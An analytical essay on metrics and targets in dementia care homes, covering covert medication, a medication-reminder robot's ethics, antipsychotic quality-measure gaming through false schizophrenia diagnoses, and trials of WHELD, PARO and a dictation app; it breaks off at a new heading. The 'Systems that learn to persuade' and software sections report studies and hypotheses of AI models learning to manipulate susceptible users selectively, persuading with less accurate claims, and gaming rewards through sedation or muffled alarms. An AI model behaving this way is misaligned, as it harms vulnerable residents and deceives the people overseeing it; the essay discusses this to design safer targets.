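Staff can get a resident to take a tablet she has refused by hiding it in jam. In England this is lawful only under strict conditions. CQC says it is likely to be appropriate only when a resident actively refuses the medicine, lacks the capacity to understand what refusing it would mean, and needs it for her health and wellbeing. Staff must first try alternatives and try to find out why she is refusing.

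Care staff, the prescriber and a relative or advocate must meet and agree that hiding the medicine is in the resident's best interests. *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers*, from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, adds that an independent advocate can take part if the resident has no family, friends or attorney to support her. Under NICE's *Quality statement 6*, the people at the meeting must then agree and record a management plan.

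The decision covers one medicine at one dose, so the home has to repeat the process when either changes. The home also needs a pharmacist's advice, because crushing a tablet designed to release its contents over 24 hours can cause an overdose. If a resident's capacity comes and goes, staff may hide the medicine only while she lacks capacity.

Homes don't always follow these rules. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, CQC rated Hilltop Hall Nursing Home inadequate partly because inspectors couldn't always find the required capacity and best-interests decisions in residents' records. Medication software can help by giving hidden doses their own code and blocking that code unless there is a current decision for that medicine. If the software records hidden doses as "taken", a home can raise its adherence figure by hiding more of them.

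### Anderson and Anderson's reminder robot

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson designed a reminder robot that treats a refusal as a conflict between duties. Its ethical principle comes from an earlier program that advised health workers. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained that program on whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the person's mind.

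The program weighs three duties: preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning one that a stronger duty can override. Every action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again after a refusal scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous, and +1 if false beliefs, fear or outside pressure have influenced it.

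The researchers gave the program four cases with the right action marked. Each number below is the right action's level minus the other action's level.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Harm prevented | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
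| Chemotherapy that would add months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery that would transform his life, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No weighted sum can produce all four answers. In the chemotherapy case, the weights on harm and benefit must add up to more than the weight on autonomy, but in the antibiotic case they must add up to less than three quarters of it.

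The program instead learns a set of minimum scores. It starts with a rule so general that every action beats every other, which gets the four cases right but also endorses the four wrong answers. It then raises the minimums until the rule excludes the wrong answers. When this would also exclude a right answer, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. It ended up preferring one action to another if at least one of these is true:

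1. It is ahead on autonomy by at least 3.
2. It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
3. It is ahead on harm by at least 1 and behind on autonomy by no more than 2.
4. It is ahead on benefit by at least 3 and behind on autonomy by no more than 2.

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or a large loss of benefit. Four cases were enough to settle all 18 possible under this scoring.

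*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, explains how they programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time a dose is due, the most harm that could come from missing it, the most benefit that could come from taking it, and how long it would take for that harm to occur or that benefit to be lost. The robot updates its duty levels as time passes and reminds the patient when reminding scores better than staying quiet. If she refuses, it waits, and it emails the overseer only when she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

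### One refusal worked through

Suppose the resident refuses her evening pill at 8 pm because it makes her dizzy, and that harm and lost benefit build up steadily over 24 hours. If the robot treats her refusal as less than fully autonomous, telling the nurse scores −1 on autonomy and waiting scores +1, so telling the nurse scores 2 points lower. How long the robot waits then depends on the third and fourth conditions.

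| What the doctor entered | When the robot tells the nurse |
|---|---|
| Severe harm (2) | After 6 hours, at 2 am |
| Some harm (1) | After 12 hours, at 8 am |
| No harm, large benefit (2) | After 18 hours, at 2 pm |
| No harm, small benefit (1) | Never |

In the first row, after six hours, telling the nurse scores +0.5 on harm and waiting scores −0.5. The difference is 1, as the third condition requires.

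This is much better than a count of doses taken, because the robot leaves her alone when little is at stake. But if the robot treated her refusal as fully autonomous, waiting would score +2 on autonomy and it would never tell the nurse, whatever the harm. Whether it should tell the nurse therefore depends mostly on whether she chose freely and knew the facts, and none of the doctor's entries covers this. *Robot Be Good* assumes a competent adult patient, yet its statement of the principle leaves out the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. The doctor's entries also cover only the harm of missing the pill, but taking it could be more harmful if the dizziness makes her fall.

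Later designs are more detailed. The version in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) has seven duties, including preventing prolonged immobility. In its example, a reminder scores 0 on autonomy, warning the patient scores −1 and notifying someone scores −2. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated robot that residents can tell to snooze, which they would probably find more useful than the four duties added in the 2017 version. After three follow-ups, the robot's options include recording or reporting the refusal as well as asking again.

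### Who supplies the judgments

The marked answers came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) later compared principles for four kinds of dilemma, including medication reminders, with the judgments of five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (88%). One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, agreement was 85%. The system had trained on 60% of the cases in the test. The test shows that the principles match what several ethicists think, but it included no residents, nurses or pharmacists.

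Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any reliance on intuition, citing evidence that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions and that professional ethicists do no better. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, reply to critics of the field in general that disagreement over extreme dilemmas is no reason to give up on ordinary ones. That seems right for reminders, where what the scores omit is a bigger problem than disagreement.

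Hooker and Kim also deny that telling a supervisor violates a patient's autonomy, since it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. They think it would do so only if it led to, say, a loss of privileges under a policy to which she had not given informed consent. In a care home, though, a report can lead staff to call her son or hide a tablet in her jam. Consent given at admission may not be valid, because Hooker and Kim require that patients have realistic alternatives to consenting, and someone who can no longer live at home may have none.

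### Rejection of care in the Minimum Data Set

The form that US homes already fill in better defines which refusals matter. Item E0800 records how often a resident rejected care "necessary to achieve the resident's goals for health and well-being", according to ResDAC's *E0800 Rejection of Care*, a guide for researchers who use the data. The codes run from 0 for never to 3 for daily. Staff do not count refusals that they have already discussed with the resident or her family and found consistent with her values, preferences or goals.

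A resident who wants to walk to the dining room but refuses the painkiller that makes walking bearable would count as rejecting care. Turning down a statin would not count if the resident prefers to take fewer tablets and has discussed this with her doctor. Kulus explains in *Is it rejection of care or resident choice?* that staff should keep coding a refusal for as long as it obstructs the resident's own goals, even if it is written into the care plan.

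The item would need changes before a home could use it as a target. It counts days, so refusing one vitamin daily scores the same as refusing everything daily. Staff also decide what fits a resident's goals, which is hardest when she can't explain them. For daily activities such as baths and music, CMS (2024) tells staff to infer the preferences of such residents from whether they seem content or resist. By the same logic, a woman who clamps her mouth shut whenever she is offered her evening tablet is expressing a preference, even if she can't make an informed decision about treatment.

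### Systems that learn to persuade

The Andersons' robot can't learn to nag, because its developers fixed the principle before anyone used the robot. A companion robot built on a language model could learn to nag if its developers rewarded it whenever a resident took a tablet. It might earn that reward by offering her a glass of water, but it might also earn it by telling her that her daughter will be upset if she doesn't take the tablet.

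Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate only them, while behaving well with everyone else. A home that tested such a robot only on its most alert residents could easily miss the problem.

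Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

These results don't apply directly to care homes. One study used simulated people, and the other measured political opinions rather than whether people took their medication. Dementia could weaken persuasion, since a resident may forget the argument before the next dose. It could also make her easier to persuade, because she hears the robot's claims several times a day, may be unable to check them, and may regard the robot as a friend.

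Banning false statements wouldn't be enough. Arriaga's experiment with 524 people used stories in which a human or robot carer stressed either the health a patient would lose by refusing medicine or the health he would gain by taking it. Both messages can be true, and a system rewarded for adherence would end up using whichever one led residents to take more tablets.

The safest approach is to exclude the number of doses taken from both the robot's reward and the vendor's fee, and to use constraints to govern how the robot handles refusals. When a resident refuses a dose, the robot could ask once why, pass on the reason if she agrees, and then drop the subject until the next dose, unless a clinician has marked the medicine as urgent. It shouldn't bring up her family's feelings. Staff should be able to read what the robot said, subject to the same privacy rules as other conversations.

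### A better target than doses taken

A better target counts a dose as a success when it is the right medicine, someone offered it properly, and the resident accepted it or knowingly declined it. "Right" means a doctor or pharmacist has recently checked the medicine against her condition and goals. "Offered properly" means she was offered the correct dose at the correct time, in a form she can swallow, without pressure. "Knowingly declined" means she had the capacity to decide, understood the consequences and had a chance to give her reason. If she lacks that capacity, a refusal should lead to a review.

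Suppose a home has 1,000 doses due in a week, not counting hidden ones, which it reports separately.

| What happened | Doses | Counts as taken | Counts under the better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right medicine, accepted | 870 | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated medicine, accepted | 60 | Yes | No |
| Right medicine, knowingly declined | 25 | No | Yes |
| Refused, reason unknown | 30 | No | No |
| Not offered, or offered wrongly | 15 | No | No |
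| Score | | 93.0% | 89.5% |

If a pharmacist gets the outdated medicines stopped, the share of doses taken falls to 92.6%, while the better target rises to 95.2%. If a robot instead pressures the residents who knowingly declined until they give in, the share of doses taken rises to 95.5%. The better target then falls to 87.0%, but only if somebody notices the pressure.

The target needs paired measures because that last condition relies on more human judgment than a count of tablets does, so there are more ways to cheat.

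| How the score could rise without helping residents | Paired measure |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve every prescription without looking | Share of reviews that change something, and side effects such as drowsiness and falls |
| Staff record refusals as informed to save time | Untreated symptoms and hospital admissions, plus outside interviews with a sample of residents who declined |
| A robot or carer pressures residents | Prompts per dose, and how often a refusal turns into acceptance after repeated asking |
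| Staff hide medicines that residents refuse | Number of hidden doses, and the share with a current decision for that medicine |

The interviews are the most expensive of these, but a home could start by interviewing residents who have declined the same medicine for a month. There should be few such residents, and their doctors ought to be talking to them anyway.

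## Setting a target for calm

Homes can record calm as easily as doses taken. Acoustic monitors count shouts in the night, and care notes list the time of each outburst. Agitation means restless, vocal or aggressive behaviour, such as pacing, calling out or hitting. Most studies find it in 40% to 60% of nursing home residents with dementia (McDermid, Henley and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of the iWHELD digital person‐centered care program on quality of life*). A target of fewer agitation alerts would be popular, because staff would have quieter shifts and relatives would worry less. But fewer alerts might mean that a resident feels better or only that she is asleep.

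### Scoring agitation

Researchers often use two questionnaires, both of which rely on a carer who knows the resident. *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life* (Ballard, Corbett and colleagues, 2018) used both.

The Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory lists 29 behaviours. The carer rates how often each one happens, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour), giving a total between 29 and 203. Severity doesn't affect the score, so pacing the corridor counts the same as hitting a neighbour if both happen equally often.

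The nursing home version of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory covers 12 kinds of disturbance, including agitation, delusions, anxiety, apathy and disturbed nights. For each one, the carer rates frequency from 1 to 4 and severity from 1 to 3, and the score is their product. The maximum score is 12 for each disturbance and 144 overall, or 120 in trials that use only ten disturbances.

Suppose a woman shouts several times a day in great distress, and a new prescription leaves her silent and staring at the floor. Her Cohen-Mansfield score falls by 5 points. Her agitation score on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory falls from 12 to 0, so a home that measured only agitation would count the prescription as a complete success. But her apathy score may rise from 0 to 12, which would leave the inventory's total unchanged.

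The same low agitation score can mean that a resident is comfortable or busy with something she enjoys. It can also mean that a drug has made her drowsy, that she has given up trying to get anyone's attention, or that nobody noticed or wrote down what she did.

### Agitation as a sign of an unmet need

According to the unmet-needs account, people with dementia often become agitated because they need something and can no longer say so or get it for themselves. A woman who pulls at her clothes may need the toilet. A man who shouts every day at four may be in pain or frightened by the noise of the shift change. Jiska Cohen-Mansfield, the psychologist after whom the inventory is named, helped develop this account. It implies that carers should look for the cause before they try to stop the behaviour, since the behaviour may be the only sign of the need.

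But agitation can also be bad in itself. It tends to go with distress and a lower quality of life, and *Impact of Antipsychotic Review and Nonpharmacological Intervention on Antipsychotic Use* (2015) notes that such symptoms can put the resident and others at risk. The interests of those others, such as a neighbour the resident hits, matter too. Some causes of agitation also can't be removed. Knowing that a resident is terrified because she believes strangers are in her room doesn't end her terror.

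Some evidence also suggests that homes can reduce agitation without meeting more needs, at least as researchers measure them. In a 2018 trial by Ballard and colleagues, the intervention reduced agitation but did not significantly change residents' unmet needs or pain. The needs questionnaire may have been too crude to detect an improvement.

Reducing agitation can be a proper aim, but the target should be based on distress and danger rather than noise. It would count an evening when a resident was frightened or hit someone, but not contented pacing or a repeated question that mostly wears out the staff. This requires someone to judge whether the resident was distressed, which is harder than counting shouts.

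### Antipsychotics and the US quality measure

American nursing homes have shown how a target in this area can go wrong even without AI. The case concerns antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia and similar illnesses but also sedate people. Doctors have often prescribed them for agitation in dementia. An antipsychotic is a chemical restraint when staff give it to control behaviour for convenience or discipline rather than to treat a medical condition.

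Trials of antipsychotics in people with Alzheimer's disease found modest improvements in aggression and psychosis over six to twelve weeks. However, none of the 18 trials measured quality of life, according to *Impact of antipsychotic review and non-pharmacological intervention on health-related quality of life* by Ballard, Orrell and colleagues. Researchers therefore had evidence that the drugs made people calmer, but not that they made them better off.

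The risks of antipsychotics include stroke, falls and faster mental decline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that older people with dementia who took the newer antipsychotics died at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of those who took a placebo, according to Acumen's *Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2023), a report for CMS. If 3 in 100 residents would have died in some period without the drug, about 5 in 100 would die with it. The FDA requires its most serious warning on the packaging. It hasn't approved antipsychotics to treat dementia itself, though it has approved one, brexpiprazole, for agitation. McDermid and colleagues say excess deaths remain a concern with that drug too.

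CMS responded to the misuse of these drugs with the antipsychotic quality measure, which counts toward a home's star rating. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, for whom an antipsychotic may be the right treatment. Homes could therefore improve their score either by giving the drugs to fewer people or by diagnosing more people with schizophrenia.

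The second way is much quicker. If 20 of a home's 100 long-stay residents take an antipsychotic, the home's rate is 20%. If staff then record schizophrenia for 15 of those 20, the calculation excludes them and the rate falls to 5 out of 85, or 5.9%, although every resident is still taking the same drugs.

Homes reported more schizophrenia after CMS introduced the measure, although the illness usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely begins in old age. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* (2021) compared homes' reports with Medicare records. In 2018, homes reported schizophrenia in 98,227 residents aged 65 or over. For 29,617 of them (30%), two years of Medicare records contained no such diagnosis, and 71% of that group had at least one antipsychotic prescription. In 52 homes, at least a fifth of all residents had one of these unsupported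 diagnoses.

Some residents with these diagnoses may have had schizophrenia but received no care for it. Members of Acumen's expert panel also said that people with schizophrenia are living longer, that more homes now specialise in mental illness, and that poorly trained staff make coding mistakes. In Acumen's comparison for 2021, only about 10% of long-stay residents with a reported diagnosis had no matching record. The two analyses used different groups and records, so the difference doesn't show that homes became more honest.

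### What inspectors found in 40 homes

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (March 2026) provides more direct evidence. The office reviewed 40 inspection reports from 2018 to 2021, chosen partly because they included citations for misuse of antipsychotics. The reports therefore show instances of false diagnosis but can't be used to estimate a national rate.

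One director of nursing told inspectors that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At another home, the reported antipsychotic rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. At a third, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in one day after a caller said that the drugs were "triggering something".

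Some homes also sent CMS "corrections" to old assessments, but inspectors found that the original assessments had been accurate. Staff at two homes said their companies had told them to record schizophrenia for anyone on an antipsychotic who had a condition under a "schizophrenia umbrella". The umbrella covered more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Some staff objected, but a director of nursing at one home refused to sign off on assessments until staff added the diagnosis.

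Doctors also took part. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old resident he had not seen or evaluated, and admitted he did so because he had already prescribed an antipsychotic. The diagnosis also helped homes satisfy the pharmacist, who must review every resident's medicines each month and question any antipsychotic prescribed without an adequate reason.

The false diagnoses distorted the statistics and also harmed residents' care. Homes treated people with dementia as though they had schizophrenia, and sometimes attributed the symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia. One 85-year-old had received the diagnosis without laboratory tests to rule out an acute illness, which a psychiatric physician assistant later judged the more likely cause of the symptoms. On the unmet-needs account, such a misdiagnosis is especially harmful because it gives staff a reason to stop looking for the need.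 Families often didn't know about the diagnosis, and one court-appointed guardian found out only when inspectors spoke to her.

### Audits, penalties and a revised measure

CMS tested off-site audits of schizophrenia reporting in 2022 and made them routine in early 2023. Auditors check whether a resident's medical records support the diagnosis. *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*, from the care provider association LeadingAge, lists the penalties for a home that fails. CMS cuts the home's quality-measure rating to one star for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by a star, and withholds its antipsychotic rate from the public website for a year. A home that admits the errors and forgoes the audit gets a lighter penalty.

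CMS announced in June 2025 that it would check the measure against insurance records, and set the new version's publication for 28 January 2026. By March, HHS OIG was describing the measure as revised. The new version checks the diagnoses that exempt residents from the measure, and it can detect drugs taken outside the seven days before an assessment, the only period the old version covered.

A determined home could still get around the measure. If a doctor makes a false diagnosis and bills for treating it, the bill will presumably count as confirmation. A home could also replace an antipsychotic with another sedating drug that the measure doesn't count. Some of Acumen's panel wanted the measure to flag inappropriate prescriptions instead of counting all of them. That would be closer to what CMS cares about, but someone would have to judge each prescription.

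HHS OIG asked CMS to publish its audit findings and to watch for homes that report many new diagnoses or often revise old assessments. CMS replied that its own inspectors had found these cases and that the review didn't reflect recent changes at CMS. Both points are fair, but neither justifies keeping the audit findings private. HHS OIG still lists all three of its recommendations as unimplemented.

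The exemption was reasonable, but it was a mistake to let homes decide who qualified for it when their own ratings depended on those decisions. An AI system could easily repeat that mistake. If staff can mark a resident as a "habitual caller" and the noise monitor then leaves her shouts out of the total, the list of habitual callers will probably grow.

### Cutting drugs with and without company

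A home can cut antipsychotics honestly and still make residents worse off. WHELD, a British programme for people with dementia in care homes, tested this in a nine-month trial with 277 residents of 16 homes. Staff at every home were trained in person-centred care, which is fitted to each resident's history and interests. The researchers then randomly assigned half the homes to a review of antipsychotic prescriptions, half to a social programme and half to exercise, so a home could have more than one. The social programme aimed to give each resident at least an hour a week of company and enjoyable activities.

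In the 2015 paper, 10 of the 20 residents taking antipsychotics in the review homes stopped, compared with none of 20 in the other homes. But in homes with the review and no social programme, residents scored 7.37 points worse on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory than in homes with neither (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 13.22). That is a large difference, since the average score at the start was about 15. In homes with both, scores were about the same as without a review.

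Stopping the drugs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Around 50 of the residents with final scores would have lived in homes that had only the review. Even if all ten who stopped were among them, each would have had to get worse by more than 35 points to produce the whole difference. Three of the ten, who had started with more severe symptoms, got worse by over 20 points on average. With so few homes, chance may account for some of the rest.

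After adjustment, the death rate was 35% in homes with neither the review nor the social programme, 28% in homes with the review alone and 19% in homes with both. The review alone may have made residents more disturbed but less likely to die, although the evidence that it reduced deaths was weak.

The same trial measured quality of life for 187 residents with DEMQOL-Proxy, a questionnaire for carers scored from 31 to 124. The drug review lowered scores by 4.54 points (interval −9.26 to 0.19), mostly because residents showed more negative emotion. The social programme raised them by 6.04 points (0.24 to 11.84). Homes with both scored about the same as homes with neither.

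Without a drug review, the social programme made Neuropsychiatric Inventory scores 5.45 points worse (0.12 to 10.77), even though it improved quality of life. A home that judged the programme by calm alone would have dropped it. Perhaps livelier residents are more disruptive, or carers who spend more time with residents notice more symptoms. The result may also be due to chance.

The larger WHELD trial that followed combined staff training, social activities and a lighter form of drug review. It randomised 847 residents of 69 homes, of whom 553 completed the nine months. This time calm and quality of life improved together, though both effects were small.

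| Trial | Residents | Quality of life | Calm | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHELD, drug review without the social programme | 277 in the whole trial | Probably worse | Worse overall symptoms, no clear change in agitation | Halved by the review |
| WHELD, social programme without drug review | 277 in the whole trial | Better by 6.04 points | Worse overall symptoms, no clear change in agitation | No clear change |
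| WHELD, combined programme | 847 | Better by 2.54 points | Agitation down by 4.27 points | No change from a low level |
| iWHELD, online version | 739 | Better by 4.99 points on a 0–100 scale | No overall change in agitation | Fewer residents on mood-altering or sedating drugs |

(The quality-of-life figures for the first two rows are averages over all homes with that component.)

iWHELD ran for 16 weeks in 149 homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 594 residents completed it. If its target had been agitation, it would have counted as a failure, although residents' lives got somewhat better and fewer of them took the drugs. *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia*, a review of 12 studies, found a similar pattern, with better quality of life but no evidence of less agitation.

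These quality-of-life scores all come from informants, so they may partly reflect how carers felt about the programme. Even so, they suggest that agitation scores can miss much of the benefit of good care.

### PARO, the robot seal

PARO is a furry robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It moves its flippers, makes seal sounds and uses AI to respond to touch and voice. The largest trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), included 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian facilities. Some residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, some had the same seal with its robotic features turned off, and the rest had their usual care.

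The researchers filmed the residents and coded how long they showed agitation, pleasure and other states. PARO reduced agitation slightly compared with usual care (effect size 0.12, where 0.2 counts as small), but no more than the switched-off seal did. Residents looked at PARO more than at the switched-off seal (effect size 0.61), which was its clearest advantage, and they also talked to it somewhat more. The researchers didn't measure quality of life, but engagement and pleasure are at least part of it.

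The three groups didn't differ on a short version of the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, which care staff completed. Many staff left the form blank or unfinished, and the researchers filled gaps with the resident's previous score. That method treats a missing observation as no change, so it could have hidden a real effect.

Some residents also became angrier in the early weeks with PARO. The videos showed that they weren't angry at the seal. Some were upset because it interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because someone took it away. An alert for raised voices would count that last case against PARO, although the anger may show that the resident liked the seal.

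Later research doesn't settle how much PARO helps. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists a 2018 study by Moyle's team in which residents with PARO took fewer steps by day and by night. Fewer steps at night may mean better sleep, but fewer by day could mean contentment or lethargy. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes research in which less agitated residents gained more from PARO, so the residents who set off the most alerts may benefit least. It also describes group sessions led by nurses, in which people with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and took less medication for mood and behaviour. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* lists four PARO trials for depression, of which only one found a significant benefit, and only at the later follow-up.

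*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared three one-hour sessions a week with the robot PARO to one session a week in Japan. The analysis covered 85 residents after a month. Carers of residents who had three sessions rated their own burden 3.29 points lower (interval 0.32 to 6.26 lower). Those residents' symptom severity also fell by 1.98 points more, but the interval ran from 4.10 points more to 0.15 points less. The trial had no group without PARO, didn't measure quality of life and stopped early because of the pandemic. One of its authors works at the institute that developed the robot.

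Relief for carers is good and may help residents indirectly. But a vendor could honestly advertise this result as a success in dementia care, even though the clearest benefit was to staff.

### What software could learn from these records

Software already played a part in the schizophrenia scandal. At some of the homes in the inspector general's review, the electronic records system flagged any resident who was on an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis, and nurses added the diagnosis in response. Staff could have cleared the flag by asking a doctor to reconsider the drug, but adding a diagnosis was faster.

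That system followed a fixed rule, but a language model that drafts assessments could learn the same behavior from examples. If its developers trained it on records from such homes, the data would include many residents with dementia who started an antipsychotic and soon afterwards received a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder, which CMS counts as schizophrenia. The model could then suggest that diagnosis for the next such resident without any instruction to cheat. A reviewer who compared its drafts with past records would find it very accurate.

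Software that recommends how to respond to agitation could go wrong in a different way. Suppose developers reward it for each evening episode that leads to few further alerts before morning, and that a home's records show these invented averages:

| Response | Further alerts that night | Hours awake next day | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative | 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Bed by 6 pm with the door shut | 0.6 | 11 | 10 |
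| Pain check, with a painkiller if needed | 0.9 | 14 | 15 |
| Half an hour of company | 1.2 | 14 | 30 |

The software would learn to recommend the sedative. If the home banned it from suggesting drugs, it would recommend an early bedtime, which works partly because a closed door muffles the microphone. Adding staff time to the objective would make no difference, because the two worst options for the resident are also the quickest. The reward also ends in the morning, so if a painkiller prevents a week of bad evenings, the software gets credit for only the first.

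In practice, staff tend to give sedatives to the most agitated residents, so a crude model of the records might predict that the drugs increase alerts. A better model, which compared each resident's evenings with and without the drug, would be more likely to predict that sedation reduces them. Improving the software's predictions could therefore make its advice worse.

This is a prediction based on how such systems learn, not a reported case. A nurse or doctor would also have to act on the advice. But the inspection reports show that staff and doctors sometimes go along with worse practices when doing so improves a score.

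### Reading calm beside other measures

A home can make its agitation count more informative by dividing it by the hours a resident is awake. Suppose a resident has six episodes a day in 15 waking hours, and a new drug cuts this to four episodes in nine waking hours. The count has fallen by a third because she is awake for fewer hours, but the rate has risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44 an hour.

This doesn't catch a resident who is awake but too drowsy or dispirited to protest, so the home needs several paired measures:

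- **Waking hours.** A wrist sensor can estimate these from movement, as researchers did with 107 Norwegian residents in *The longitudinal association between the use of antihypertensive medications and 24-hour sleep*. It may mistake someone sitting still for someone asleep, so staff should check a few of its readings in person.
- **Engagement.** A carer could note at a few random times each day whether the resident is doing something, talking to someone or looking at what is going on around her.
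- **Pain.** Staff should assess it while she moves as well as at rest, with or without software that reads her face.
- **Drug doses.** The record should include every sedating drug, not only antipsychotics, and every extra dose that staff give as needed.

The measures are most useful together. One unusual day means little, so the home should compare a resident's typical month before and after a change.

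| Agitation | Waking hours | Engagement | Pain | Sedating drugs | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Steady | Up | Steady or down | Steady or down | She is more comfortable or has more to do | Carry on |
| Down | Down | Down | Unclear | Up | Sedation | Ask the prescriber to review the drugs |
| Down | Steady | Down | Steady or up | Steady | Withdrawal, low mood or illness | Examine her and spend time with her |
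| Down | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Possibly missed episodes | Check the sensors and the notes |
| Up | Steady | Steady or down | Up | Steady | Untreated pain | Find and treat the cause |
| Up | Up | Up | Steady | Down | She is livelier after a drug cut | Check for distress or danger before restoring the drug |
| Up | Steady | Down | Steady | Down | The drug cut left a gap in her care | Add company and activities, and review the cut |

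Pain is unclear in the second row because a sedated resident may stop showing the signs of pain that carers and software look for, so a low pain score soon after a sedative is weak evidence that she is comfortable.

If a contract or a reward depends on calm, the home also has to decide how to count days when a resident receives a sedative. Leaving those days out would repeat the flaw in the schizophrenia exemption, because staff could remove a resident's worst days from the record by sedating her. Counting each one as an agitated day is safer, but it would be unfair to a home whose residents need the drugs. An outside clinician could therefore approve exceptions, and the home could publish how many there are.

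## Setting a target for workload and efficiency

Efficiency metrics measure the resources that care uses, such as staff minutes, cost per bed or the length of stay that nH Predict forecast, but not what residents got from that care. A target that rewards saving staff minutes would therefore favour sedating a resident over spending half an hour with them. But homes can't ignore efficiency, because carers have less time for residents when they have to queue for a computer.

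### How staff shortages harm residents

The shortage of carers is particularly severe in Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that the country will be short 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care already has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese economy as a whole. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage. The work also injures people, and in a government survey 14.3% of those who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

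Staff turnover also harms residents. They wait longer for help getting to the toilet when a post is empty, and each new carer has to learn that Ruth likes to choose her own scarf. Earlier research has linked high turnover to lower quality of care, according to a brief by three economists for the Cato Institute, a US think tank.

A tool that reduces carers' physical strain or frustration could therefore help residents even if nobody spends the saved minutes with them, provided it keeps good carers in the job. A home can check whether it keeps them. Anyone who claims a saving should be able to say what the tool saved, where the time or money went and whether residents gained. The research mostly covers only what the tool saved.

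### Dictated notes in German homes

Voize is a smartphone app that turns a nurse's dictation into structured entries, which the nurse approves before they go into the record. For *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 registered nurses at 14 German homes. Observers followed them through a whole morning shift before the homes introduced the app and another about eight weeks afterwards. The observers timed each documentation task, including walking to a computer and waiting for a free one.

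Average documentation time fell from 54 minutes a shift to 39. The adjusted saving was 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 22), or 28%. Nearly all of the saving came from spending less time writing entries and rough notes, while nurses spent slightly longer checking entries and looking things up. Among the 44 nurses who completed the study, a quarter saved more than 22 minutes, and another quarter saved less than three minutes or took longer than before.

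A saving of 15 minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour shift. Schwabe and colleagues cite earlier estimates that documentation takes around 30% of nurses' working time, but the nurses they observed spent only about 11% of the shift on it. A manager who applied the 28% cut in documentation time to the older estimate would expect to save 40 minutes. The nurses also overestimated the saving, reporting 31 minutes, about twice what the observers recorded. A home should therefore measure its savings by timing the work rather than asking staff to recall how long it took.

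The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't record how many residents each nurse looked after during each observed shift, so a quieter second shift could explain some of the difference. The lead author and all the observers worked for the company that makes voize. Researchers from Charité, Berlin's university hospital, trained the observers, who had no bonuses tied to the results but knew which shifts came after the app was introduced. The observers didn't consistently record the time nurses spent disinfecting their phones.

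It is unknown how nurses used the 15 minutes they saved. They may have sat with residents, taken a proper break or started the next task earlier. They reported fewer interruptions but were no more satisfied with their workplace. The researchers did not measure outcomes for residents, and nobody audited the records for accuracy. Nurses' ratings of how complete their documentation was fell from 3.27 to 2.83 out of 5, although this could be chance because the researchers tested many questions. If nurses saved some of the time by leaving things out of their notes, residents may have been worse off.

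### Notes from recorded conversations in Austria

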